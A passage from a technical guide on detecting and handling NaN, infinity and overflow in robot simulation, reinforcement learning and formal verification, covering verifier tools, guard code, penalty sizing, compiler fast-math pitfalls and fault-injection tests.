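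STLRom also computes interval robustness, which is the range of values that an unfinished run's final robustness could still take. This suggests a better way to handle invalid steps. A monitor can treat the margin at an invalid step as anywhere from minus infinity to plus infinity. It should do the same for all later steps, since they may follow an automatic reset. Run A's robustness then lies between minus infinity and 0.5, which leaves the verdict open. Run B's lies between minus infinity and −0.1, so Run B is a violation whatever happened at step 3.

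Ignoring NaN is safe for some requirements. "The robot eventually reaches the door" needs only one good step, so if a maximum that skips NaN is positive, the requirement is satisfied. This is no longer safe when the requirement is negated. "Not eventually closer than 0.3 metres" means the same as the requirement above, and its robustness is minus a maximum, so skipping a NaN can again hide a violation.

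A falsifier can also lose a counterexample when it compares runs:

```
best = run(inputs[0])
for x in inputs[1:]:
    rho = run(x)
    if rho < best: best = rho
```

If the first run returns NaN, `best` stays NaN, so even a run with a robustness of −5 would go unrecorded.

Giving every invalid run a robustness of minus infinity avoids this, but the falsifier then treats a blow-up as the worst possible violation, and the search concentrates on breaking the simulator instead of finding dangerous behaviour. It is better to leave invalid runs out of the ranking, save their inputs and report how many there were. "No counterexample in 1,000 runs" is much weaker evidence if 50 of the runs were invalid, particularly as hard collisions and sudden manoeuvres are the most likely to make the physics simulation fail.

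### What a proof over real numbers leaves out

A proof can cover infinitely many runs, but only those that match its assumptions. Suppose a motor's speed v moves halfway to the commanded speed u at every step, and the load on a bearing, as a fraction of its maximum, is v²/(1 + v²). In C, with 32-bit numbers:

```
float v_new = 0.5f * v + 0.5f * u;
float sq    = v_new * v_new;
float load  = sq / (1.0f + sq);
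```

Over the real numbers, the load is provably at least 0 and less than 1 at any speed, because the numerator is smaller than the denominator. But if v is 4 × 10^19 and u is 0, the new speed is 2 × 10^19, its square overflows to infinity, and the load is inf/inf, which is NaN. A monitor that tests `load > 1` also finds no violation.

The proof needs two additions before its result applies to the program. The first is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, which limits each state variable. Here it can be −10 ≤ v ≤ 10. If the command is also between −10 and 10, the new speed is at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Rounding can't push it above 10, because 10 is a floating-point number.

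The second addition is a check that no intermediate result overflows or becomes undefined within those limits. The square is at most 100, the denominator lies between 1 and 101, and the load is at most about 0.99, so neither infinity nor NaN can occur.

An invariant that only requires values to be finite would be too weak, since 4 × 10^19 is finite. Limits on the state may also be too weak by themselves. If a controller computes `exp(20 * error)` in 32-bit arithmetic and the invariant allows errors of up to 5 metres, the result overflows to infinity for any error above about 4.44 metres.

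The proof also assumes that the command lies between −10 and 10. A NaN command doesn't meet that condition, so the proof does not apply to it, and the program has to reject such commands at run time. Rewriting the load as `1 - 1/(1 + sq)` avoids the NaN by returning 1 for an infinite square, but it hides the overflow, so these steps would still be needed.

Finding an invariant is much harder for a full physics engine, with its contacts and repeated approximations. Sometimes none exists. The explicit Euler spring from the section on blow-ups doubles its energy at every step, so its energy eventually exceeds any finite limit.

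### Tools that look for NaN and overflow

CBMC is a bounded model checker for C. It unrolls a program's loops a limited number of times, translates the result into a logical formula, and uses a solver to search for inputs that would violate an assertion. *Property checking* lists the options `--float-overflow-check` for infinite results and `--nan-check` for NaN. Without limits on the motor's speed, the first option should flag the square and the second should flag the division.

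According to Diffblue's *CProver manual*, the NaN option checks only operations that create a NaN, so it flags `0.0/0.0` but not `NAN + 0.0`. If the motor's command arrived as NaN, the NaN could pass through all three lines unflagged. The option also doesn't cover type casts or access to members of a structure, and simulators often keep their state in structures. Adding `assert(isfinite(load))` after the last line would catch a non-finite load wherever it came from.

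ESBMC, another bounded model checker, also accepts such assertions, but a limited search can stop too early. By default, its incremental search goes up to 50 loop passes, according to ESBMC. The 32-bit spring produces its first infinity at step 231, so the search would end before an assertion that every value is finite failed. An assertion that the position stays within 2 metres would fail at step 4.

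ESBMC can also prove a property for any number of passes by k-induction. It shows that the property holds for the first k passes, and that whenever the property holds for k passes in a row, from any starting point, it also holds for the next. The motor's speed limit meets this condition with k = 1. The requirement that the spring's state stay finite does not, because a finite but huge position can lead to an overflow on the next pass.

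Assumptions in these tools need as much care as assertions. ESBMC ignores any execution in which the condition given to `__ESBMC_assume` is false. Because `x < 5` is false when `x` is NaN, a successful result under that assumption doesn't cover a NaN input.

A verifier can miss NaN faults if it models a program's variables in a different number format. Early versions of ESBMC represented floating-point variables as fixed-point numbers, which have no NaN. They therefore could not find the fault in a program that copies x to y and asserts `x == y`, which fails if x is NaN. A fixed-point model suits controllers that run in fixed-point arithmetic. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers* (Bessa, Abreu and colleagues, 2014) checked controllers for a ball balancing on a beam and found errors more effectively than traditional simulation tools.

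*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's history, says that ESBMC's IEEE 754 support was consolidated between 2015 and 2018. *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (2020) reports that the tool was competitive with CBMC and other leading verifiers on a large set of floating-point programs.

Frama-C's Eva plug-in computes a range that contains every value a variable could have. By default, it raises an alarm at any operation that could produce infinity or NaN (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026, *The Eva plug-in*), but users can choose to allow infinity alone, or both infinity and NaN. The ranges may be too wide, so some alarms are false. In the motor code, for example, simple interval arithmetic treats the two factors of `v_new * v_new` as independent and gets a range from −100 to 100, so it looks as if the denominator could be zero. Eva has a setting that subdivides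 such expressions to get tighter ranges.

After an alarm, Eva continues the analysis as if the result were finite. It can therefore mark a later assertion that the load is finite as valid, even though the alarm shows that the load might not be finite. Bühler and colleagues write that "each alarm, in general, is also an assumption". A reviewer who sees only the valid assertions, without the alarms, could be badly misled.

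Older tools could also reason wrongly from a NaN. A bug report for the Magnesium version of Frama-C describes a function specified to return NaN. After a call to this function, Frama-C's WP plug-in proved the statement "false". Anything follows from a contradiction, so WP could have proved any safety property at that point in the program.

KeY, a verifier for Java, lets programmers state that a result must be neither NaN nor infinite. In one published example, a method scales a rectangle, and its coordinates must not become NaN. The solver found a counterexample when the inputs had no limits, but the proof succeeded once they had definite ranges. The motor example needs bounds for the same reason.

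*Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (Gilot, Bergström and Darulova, 2026) extends Stainless, a verifier for the programming language Scala, to require proof that neither side of any floating-point comparison is NaN. In one example, a function shortens a vector if its length exceeds a maximum. If the maximum is NaN, the comparison is false and the function returns the vector at full length. Stainless finds this case automatically. A speed limiter in a robot could fail in the same way.

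Code in Apache Spark, a data-processing framework, computes `2.0 * label * prediction`. If `label` is extremely large and `prediction` is 0, `2.0 * label` overflows to infinity, and multiplying that by 0 gives NaN, although both inputs are finite. Regrouping the multiplications fixed the problem, and Stainless then proved that the function never returns NaN for finite inputs.

Gilot and colleagues also tested Stainless on 103 functions from public GitHub code, and for 82 per cent of them it either proved the specification or found a counterexample. It also verified all of the benchmarks from KeY. The results are encouraging for reward terms and constraint predicates, which are often functions of similar size, but they don't show that the method would work on a complete physics engine. The solvers have no built-in support for functions such as sine and exponential, so Stainless relies on a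 few verified properties of each, for example that a sine lies between −1 and 1. These properties were enough for more than half of the GitHub functions.

Following a coding rule takes less work than writing a proof. MISRA C:2023, a set of rules for C in critical systems, has a directive on values that may be infinite or NaN. MathWorks, whose Polyspace tool checks for it, gives four cases. Three break the directive: using a value without a test, testing only `!isnan(x)`, and testing only `!isinf(x)`. The fourth, testing `isfinite(x)`, complies. For this example, the user has to turn on an option to make Polyspace consider non-finite values.

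### When the world model is a neural network

A learned world model replaces the equations of motion with a neural network that predicts the next state. The leading verifiers can check some properties of networks with more than a million neurons, but proofs about neural networks usually treat them as functions of real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that numerical differences between real arithmetic and the running code are large enough to invalidate many of these proofs.

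Their example is SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks apply to each neuron's output. Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but slightly less at x = 15.0000029. The test program excludes infinity and NaN before it checks that the function never decreases, so a proof would not have covered them. For an infinite input, SoftSign gives inf/inf, which is NaN.

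Verifying the code itself avoids this mismatch, but current tools do this poorly. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Adding explicit code for the mathematical functions made little difference.

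Proving that a network doesn't overflow is much easier than proving that its predictions are safe, because rough bounds may be enough. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 inputs of at most 10, with weights of at most 2. Its output is at most 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000, and every further layer of this kind multiplies the bound by 200. The bound stays within the 32-bit range for 16 layers, but exceeds the 16-bit format's maximum of 65,504 at the second layer.

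A world model also feeds its predictions back in as inputs, so the bound keeps growing. With four such layers, the bound exceeds the 32-bit range in the fifth simulated step. Limiting every predicted state to a fixed range restores the invariant, and the proof then needs to cover only one step. The limit guarantees finite numbers, but a clipped prediction may still describe a state that the real machine could never reach.

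A network can also hide an invalid input. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and a programmer who exports a network to C might write it as `x > 0 ? x : 0`, which also turns NaN into 0. A NaN from a broken sensor would disappear in the first layer, and the network would return an ordinary prediction that passes every finiteness check on its output. The check for NaN therefore has to come before the first layer.

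## Adding guards and testing that they work

A guard detects non-finite or implausibly large values and responds in a defined way. To add one, a developer first tests the raw state, then saves the states that led to the failure, chooses a response and finally repairs the cause.

### Testing the state after each physics step

The test belongs directly after each physics step, before any reward, termination check or constraint predicate reads the state. Further on, a clip, a mask or an automatic reset may already have replaced the invalid value with an ordinary one. For a MuJoCo task with four physics steps per action, the loop could look like this, where `qpos` and `qvel` are the engine's positions and velocities:

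```
def advance(model, data, action):
    if not (np.abs(action) <= 1).all():
        return "bad action"
    data.ctrl[:] = action
    for i in range(4):
        t = data.time
        mujoco.mj_step(model, data)
        if not (data.time > t):
            return "automatic reset"
        if not ((np.abs(data.qpos) <= POS_MAX).all()
                and (np.abs(data.qvel) <= VEL_MAX).all()):
            return "bad state"
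    return "ok"
```

As in the repaired reward for the track robot, one comparison can check that a value is both finite and within its limits, provided the limits are finite. Testing the action first shows whether the policy or the physics failed first, which is often hard to tell from a crash. The clock test misses a reset in the first physics step of an episode because the clock was already at zero, so it is better to turn `autoreset` off as well.

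The limits should come from the physics of the machine. Suppose a 20 kg walker has motors that deliver at most 500 watts in total. Over an eight-second episode they can add 4,000 joules, and a fall from 2 metres adds about 390. If all that energy went into forward motion, the walker would reach 21 m/s. A torso speed limit of 25 m/s therefore leaves some margin, and a distance limit of 200 metres is enough. Joints need their own limits because a light foot can move much faster than the body. Running the guard on recordings of normal behaviour will show whether any limit is too tight.

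On a graphics processor, the program can run the same test for all environments without waiting for the result:

```
bad |= ~((qpos.abs() <= pos_max).all(dim=1)
         & (qvel.abs() <= vel_max).all(dim=1))
```

Once an environment's `bad` flag is true, it stays true until the reset routine clears it, so the task code needs to read it only once per action. Modular's *nan_check* similarly divides the work between two routines. One counts the NaNs and infinities on the device, and the other raises the error on the main processor.

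The arithmetic in a NaN check adds little run time. In *Floating-Point Error Handling in C++*, Johnny's Software Lab timed a loop of square roots at 0.045 seconds without a NaN check and 0.046 seconds with one. A loop of simple additions might slow down more, because square roots leave much of the processor idle. But a physics step does far more work per state value than one comparison.

NVIDIA's *Defensive MD*, an example for simulating molecules, puts the steps in a different order. It scales down any force above a maximum before it looks for NaN. This helps a simulation survive a bad starting arrangement, but it can hide the fault from the NaN check. Suppose the code computes the length of the force vector in 32-bit arithmetic by squaring its components. For a force of 10^30, the square overflows, the length is infinite, and the scaling factor of 10/inf is 0. Two atoms almost on top of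 each other would then exert no force on each other, and the NaN check would pass. To catch this, the code has to check the raw force before scaling it.

### Saving the states before a failure

By the time a value becomes NaN, the state often no longer shows what went wrong, but a rolling buffer of earlier states can preserve that evidence. If the user starts training with `--enable-nan-guard True`, mjlab's NaN guard keeps the last 100 states of every environment. At the first NaN or infinity, it saves the model and the buffered states of up to five affected environments to disk. It also lists all the affected environments, including any whose states it didn't save. The user can then step through the saved states in a viewer.

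The guard stops after this first dump, so it doesn't record a second, unrelated fault later in the run. It also tests only for NaN and infinity, so the 100 saved states can be too few to show how a blow-up began. The explicit Euler spring from the section on blow-ups first produces an infinity at step 231 in 32-bit arithmetic. The oldest saved state would be from about step 132, when the mass was already some 7 × 10^19 metres away.

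A longer buffer is practical, since for 4,096 robots with 70 state values each, storing 100 states per robot in 32-bit format takes about 115 megabytes, and storing 300 takes about 344. mjlab's list of saved data doesn't include the motor commands, so a developer who wants to replay the failure exactly should log those too, along with any random pushes and randomised model parameters.

### Choosing a response

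| Response | When it fits | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Development, automated tests, safety evaluation | Nothing: the run stops with an error and the saved states |
| Discard the episode | The starting state was already faulty, before the policy acted | Nothing, but the count of invalid episodes goes up |
| Truncate | A cause the policy can't influence, such as a random push that the task applied with far too much force | The valid steps, with a value estimate for the last valid state |
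| Terminate with a penalty | Any blow-up that the policy's actions could have caused | The valid steps and a low final reward |

If the cause of an infinity or NaN is still unknown, it is safer to apply a penalty during training, because this still discourages the action responsible, and to halt during evaluation.

Truncation needs care because many algorithms then add an estimate of future value. If the episode stopped in a state that contains NaN, the estimate is normally NaN too. If the engine has reset itself, the estimate is for a healthy robot in the reference pose. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99, that estimate could be as high as 100, and the agent would not be penalized for the blow-up. mjlab's *Terminations* states the general rule that an agent should estimate future value beyond a truncation but not beyond a failure. To truncate after a blow-up, the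 program should drop the step that led to the invalid state and use the value of the last valid state.

mjlab's termination term, `nan_detection`, ends the episode in any environment whose physics state contains NaN or infinity, and the other environments continue. With `time_out=False`, it counts as a failure, so the learner estimates no value beyond it. The term does not set a penalty, so a task that charges for time still needs one. The reward code also has to replace the reward for the final step, which may itself be NaN.

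A run-time safety filter on a real machine can't end the episode, so it needs a fallback command. The command must not depend on any value that failed the check, and it must be safe from every state the filter accepts. Braking works for the wheeled robot in the previous section because h ≥ 0 means it can still stop before the wall, as long as h allows for the delay of one control step. Zero torque would make an arm drop its load, and a drone can't stop its rotors in flight. Repeating the last command is risky because that command may have been to accelerate. Developers can test a fallback by applying it in simulation from many recorded valid states.

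### Halting or continuing across thousands of environments

Suppose one step in 100 million is invalid, and a training run with 4,096 environments needs two billion steps. A program that halts at every fault would stop about 20 times, interrupting 4,095 working simulations each time. Ending only the affected episodes would lose at most 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or 0.001 per cent of the data.

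The case for halting is that a low average failure rate can hide faults at the moment that matters most. mjlab's documentation calls the termination term "a band-aid, not a cure" and gives grasping as an example. If the simulation fails whenever the hand closes on an object, the episode ends before the reward arrives, and the policy never learns to grasp. In a run of a million episodes, perhaps only 500 reach the object and 450 of those fail, which is 0.045 per cent of all episodes but 90 per cent of the grasps. A penalty makes this worse because it teaches the robot to keep its hand away.

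A long training run can reasonably continue after a fault if faults are rare, spread evenly over the task and no more frequent than before. The program should still halt when the fault rate passes a fixed limit, and the developer should check the rate separately for key events such as a grasp. Halting at the first fault is worth the interruption after a change to the physics or reward code, and in every safety evaluation. mjlab recommends always using the NaN guard first, and using the termination term only while looking for a permanent fix.

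### Sizing the penalty

The earlier example of a task that charges for time gives a general rule for agents that learn from discounted rewards. If r_min is the lowest reward for a valid step, and it is negative, the worst valid future is worth

r_min × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_min / (1 − γ).

The reward for the invalid step must be lower than the discounted sum of the worst valid reward repeated forever. For the track robot, whose worst valid step has a reward of about −12.5, it must be below −1,250 with γ = 0.99. This sum also applies to a task with a time limit if the learner estimates value beyond the limit. If a valid ending such as a fall has a reward lower than the sum, the reward for the invalid step must be lower than that of the fall.

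Search methods that rank whole runs need a different rule, because a run may build up a high score before it blows up. The program should replace the run's entire score with one below the lowest possible valid total. If the lowest valid reward is −1 per step and a run lasts 300 steps, −301 is enough.

A very large penalty can disturb training. The earlier batch has 98,304 samples, with one invalid step at step 20 and ordinary advantages of around 1. Normalisation shrinks those advantages to about an eleventh of their size if the penalty is 1,250, but only to about three-quarters if it is 100. Limiting how negative a valid reward can get, after the finiteness check, allows a smaller penalty.

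### Repairing the cause

The repair starts from a saved state, replayed on the main processor in 64-bit arithmetic. It helps to change one thing at a time, starting with settings that leave the task itself alone:

1. Halve the time step and double the number of physics steps per action, so that the policy still acts at the same intervals. If the growth stops, the step was too long for the stiffness of the model. If a NaN still appears at the same simulated moment, an undefined operation is more likely.
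2. Give the solver more rounds of approximation.
3. Limit the forces that the controller can command.
4. Correct the model, including very light bodies, wrong inertias and starting poses that overlap.

A changed setting doesn't always take effect. According to mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting*, the library ignores simulation options, including the time step, in a robot's own XML file, so the user has to set them in the task's configuration. Printing the time step from the compiled model takes one line of code and can prevent an experiment with the wrong value.

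Some NaNs come from outside the physics. Li, Baranowski and colleagues (2025), in *Array Programming on GPUs*, traced persistent NaNs in a neural-network library to a user's input array. The user had assumed the array was filled with zeros, but it contained whatever was already in memory. Closed-source software also makes causes harder to find. The *mjlab Technical Report* (2026) notes that PhysX, Isaac Lab's physics engine, was closed-source until recently, which made low-level debugging difficult.

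Confirming a repair takes more steps than finding the fault did. If one step in a million was invalid before the repair, a run of a million steps would have a 37 per cent chance of being clean even if the repair had failed. For three million steps, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The saved states are also useful as permanent tests, because a later change to the model can bring the fault back.

### Stable-Baselines3's VecCheckNan

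Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_check_nan* shows that `VecCheckNan` checks the end-of-episode flags as well as the actions, observations and rewards. Its message includes the last action if the task produced the invalid value, or the last observation if the policy did.

By default, the wrapper prints one warning and then stops checking for the rest of the run, so the log is the same whether the run produces one NaN or a million. Setting `warn_once=False` makes it warn every time, and `raise_exception=True` makes it stop with an error. The wrapper also checks for infinity by default, but it doesn't support actions in dictionary form.

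The wrapper has no access to the simulator's state, and it accepts a speed of 10^9 m/s. It also doesn't check the dictionary of extra information. When an episode ends, Stable-Baselines3 automatically resets the environment, returns the first observation of the new episode and puts the last observation of the old one in that dictionary. If a NaN ended the episode, the wrapper may therefore check only the valid new observation, while a learner that treats the ending as a truncation would compute a value from the invalid old one.

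### Traps and debugging modes

On a CPU, a trap can stop the program at the operation that creates a NaN. Traps are off by default, and the GNU C library's `feenableexcept` function can turn them on individually, according to the Linux man-pages' *fenv(3)*. The useful ones here are invalid operation, division by zero and overflow. PYTHIA (2025), a particle-physics simulator, has a debugging option that leaves out the trap for inexact results, because even 1.0/3.0 would trigger it. An invalid-operation trap should also fire at `height < 0.8` when the height is NaN, because the floating-point standard specifies that exception for ordering comparisons with NaN.

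Traps are suitable for halting a run but not for recovering from errors. When Johnny's Software Lab set up a recovery point for every number in the square-root loop, the run took 6.56 seconds instead of 0.045. Support also varies between platforms. Jolt Physics, a game physics engine, offers its trap option only on Windows. According to Gnulib's *feenableexcept*, a trap on macOS 12.5 with an Arm processor sends a different signal from the usual one, which a standard handler would miss. Optimised code may also cause false alarms by carrying out a division early and then discarding the result. According to *nan propagation*, when one instruction processes several numbers at once, they share a single trap handler and status register, so the trap alone doesn't identify the number that failed.

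NVIDIA's graphics processors have no such traps, so software has to inspect the results. GPU-FPX, a tool built by Li and colleagues, does this for compiled GPU programs. It found infinities or NaNs in 36 of more than 150 benchmarks and applications, all run on the data supplied with them. It slowed programs about 30-fold on average, which is acceptable for replaying a saved failure but not for training. AMD's processors expose some exception information, which a tool called FloatGuard uses.

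The numerical libraries have their own modes:

- NumPy's option to raise errors, for example inside `with np.errstate(invalid="raise", divide="raise", over="raise")`, covers only NumPy's own operations, not a physics engine written in C. NumPy's *Floating point error handling* adds that threads can have separate settings, so a worker thread may still be using the defaults.
- PyTorch's anomaly detection raises an error when the backward pass produces a NaN, and prints where the forward pass created the failing operation. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.anomaly_mode* recommends it only for debugging because it slows the program. It doesn't look for infinities or check the forward pass, so a NaN reward shows up only once it reaches a gradient. It can also conflict with CUDA graphs, a way of replaying GPU work quickly, as Yifan, in *Autograd.set_detect_anomaly clashes with CUDA Graphs*,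 reports.
- JAX's `jax_debug_nans` checks the output of each compiled function and, if it finds a NaN, runs the function again one operation at a time to locate the source. JAX warns that this adds many transfers between processors and also stops on NaNs that a program creates on purpose. If the NaN appears only in the compiled version, JAX prints a warning and continues. An infinity may never reach the output, so finding one usually means turning compilation off or using `checkify`, which adds checks inside the compiled code.

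These modes help to find the operation at fault after the check on the raw state has detected a problem, but they do not replace that check.

### Compiler options that remove the check

A compiler may remove a correct NaN test from the finished program. The compiler option `-ffast-math`, which programmers use to speed up calculations, includes `-ffinite-math-only`, which lets the compiler assume that NaN and infinity never occur. In GCC Bugzilla's *Problems with -ffast-math and isnan* (2006), a user reports that `isnan` fails in a small program that reads the text "NaN" as a number and tests it. A GCC developer replied that the option means no NaNs.

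Under this option, GCC replaces `isnan(x)` with 0, so `assert(!isnan(x))` can never fail. It also removes the older test `x != x`, as Richard (2009) explains on the GCC mailing list. *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (2021) adds that the compiler may replace `x - x` and `x * 0.0` with 0, which can erase a NaN that the program would otherwise produce.

Range checks aren't safe either. If the compiler assumes NaN never occurs, it can replace `!(z >= 0.8)`, which catches NaN, with `z < 0.8`, which doesn't, because the two are equivalent for every other value.

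Compiler developers disagree about whether fast-math mode should remove `isnan` tests. In *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?*, a 2021 discussion, Chris Tetreault argues that a programmer who turns the option on has promised that there are no NaNs, and that removing a branch from a busy loop can save a lot of time. Another participant describes a real-time program that needs both the speed and the test. Its calculations never create NaNs, but its input array uses them to mark elements to skip. Intel's and Microsoft's compilers kept `isnan` working in their fast modes, so the same source code could be safe with one compiler and not with another.

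For a guard, the argument for removing the test fails, because the guard exists for the case in which the promise turns out to be false. The simplest remedy is to add `-fno-finite-math-only` after `-ffast-math`. If the physics code needs the option for speed, the guards can go in a separate file that the build compiles without it. A third way is to inspect the bits as an integer:

```
int finite_bits(const float *x) {
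    uint32_t u;
    memcpy(&u, x, sizeof u);
    return (u & 0x7f800000u) != 0x7f800000u;
}
```

The mask selects the eight exponent bits, which are all 1 only for infinity and NaN. This function can't recover a NaN that the compiler has already simplified away in the physics code.

The Clang compiler can warn about code that uses infinity under these options, but libraries may silence the warning, as Boost's *Fix clang warning when compiling with -ffast-math* does inside its own infinity test. NVIDIA's fast mode for GPUs instead approximates division and treats extremely small numbers as zero. Li and colleagues describe how a GPU divides by multiplying by a reciprocal, so 0 divided by 10^−40 could become 0 × inf, which is NaN, instead of the correct answer, 0.

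### Testing the guards with injected faults

A guard that has never fired may be working, or it may be broken. A fault-injection test turns the earlier audit of termination conditions into code that runs automatically, and extends it to the reward, cost and constraint functions. For Walker2D, with nine positions and nine velocities, the core of the test is short:

```
@pytest.mark.parametrize("bad", [nan, inf, -inf])
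@pytest.mark.parametrize("i", range(18))
def test_invalid_state(i, bad):
    s = healthy_state()
    s[i] = bad
    assert terminated(s)
    assert reward(s) == INVALID_REWARD
    assert cost(s) == 1
    assert not constraint_ok(s)
```

This gives 54 cases and 216 verdicts. The assertions need the same care as the checks, because `assert cost(s) == 1` fails if the cost is NaN, but `assert not cost(s) < 1` passes.

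Further cases cover faults that this loop can't find:

- The healthy state must pass every function, because a guard that rejects everything would also pass the test above.
- A finite but impossible value, such as 10^9, tests the magnitude limits.
- A real violation next to a NaN, in both orders, tests whether a minimum or maximum loses the violation.
- With the guard removed, the test must fail. If it still passes, it is not testing the guard.

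The whole set of tests then has to run again on the build used for training or evaluation, with the same compiler options, number format and processor, and with JAX functions compiled. The test should supply the NaN at run time, as the code in the GCC bug report did by reading it from text, because a compiler may compute the result for a constant at compile time. Guards shouldn't be `assert` statements, since Python's `-O` option and C's `NDEBUG` setting remove them.

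The last test triggers a real blow-up and checks the response from start to finish. NVIDIA's molecular example places two atoms 0.001 ångströms apart to check that its detector stops the run. A robot task can start with a foot deep in the floor or use a far too long time step. The test should confirm that the guard fires, the saved file opens, the count goes up by one, the next episode starts clean and the other environments continue normally.

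The learner's guard also needs a test. An example in the documentation for torchbearer, a PyTorch training library, multiplies the loss by NaN at batch 5, which should end the run. Stable-Baselines3's guide has a test environment that returns NaN in 1 per cent of steps and infinity in another 1 per cent. With `raise_exception=True`, a run stops at the first invalid value, after about 50 steps on average, so it tests either NaN or infinity but not both. Two deterministic tests, one for each value, would cover both.

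### Counting invalid episodes

Functions such as NumPy's `nanmean` skip NaN, so a policy can look better than others because it breaks the simulator more often on difficult terrain. Suppose a robot scores 100 on each of 50 easy terrains and would score 20 on each of 50 hard ones, for a true average of 60. If the simulation produces NaN on 40 of the hard terrains, `nanmean` returns 86.7.

Every reported average therefore needs the number of valid and invalid episodes beside it. A success rate can also be reported with a range, like the share of unsafe episodes in the previous section.

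For each invalid episode, a useful log entry records where the check failed (action, state, reward or loss), the first variable affected, whether its value was NaN, infinite or finite but too large, and when in the episode this happened. mjlab logs its NaN terminations as `Episode_Termination/nan_term`. The running total of invalid episodes should be an integer that resets don't clear, and plotting invalid episodes per million steps helps reveal a rising rate early.

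### Review checklist

- The program checks each action before the physics and the raw state after every physics step.
- Every limit is finite, comes from the machine's physics and has an upper and a lower side.
- No clip, mask or automatic reset acts before the check.
- Bonuses, continued episodes and safe verdicts all require a comparison that is false for NaN.
- A buffer saves the states and commands before a failure, and reaches back to the start of the growth.
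- The response to an invalid state is written down separately for training and for evaluation.
- The learner never computes a value from an invalid state or from the pose after an automatic reset.
- The penalty is worse than the worst valid future, including the cost of a fall.
- The reset routine clears stored actions, histories, averages and the solver's starting guess.
- Running statistics receive only values that have passed the check.
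- A safety filter checks its limits, its solver's status and its answer, and has a tested fallback.
- The build doesn't assume finite arithmetic in any file that contains a guard.
- Injected NaN, infinity and minus infinity give the expected verdict for every state variable and every function, on the final build.
- `VecCheckNan`, if the task uses it, raises an error or warns every time.
- Every report gives the number of invalid episodes, and training halts if their rate passes a set limit.
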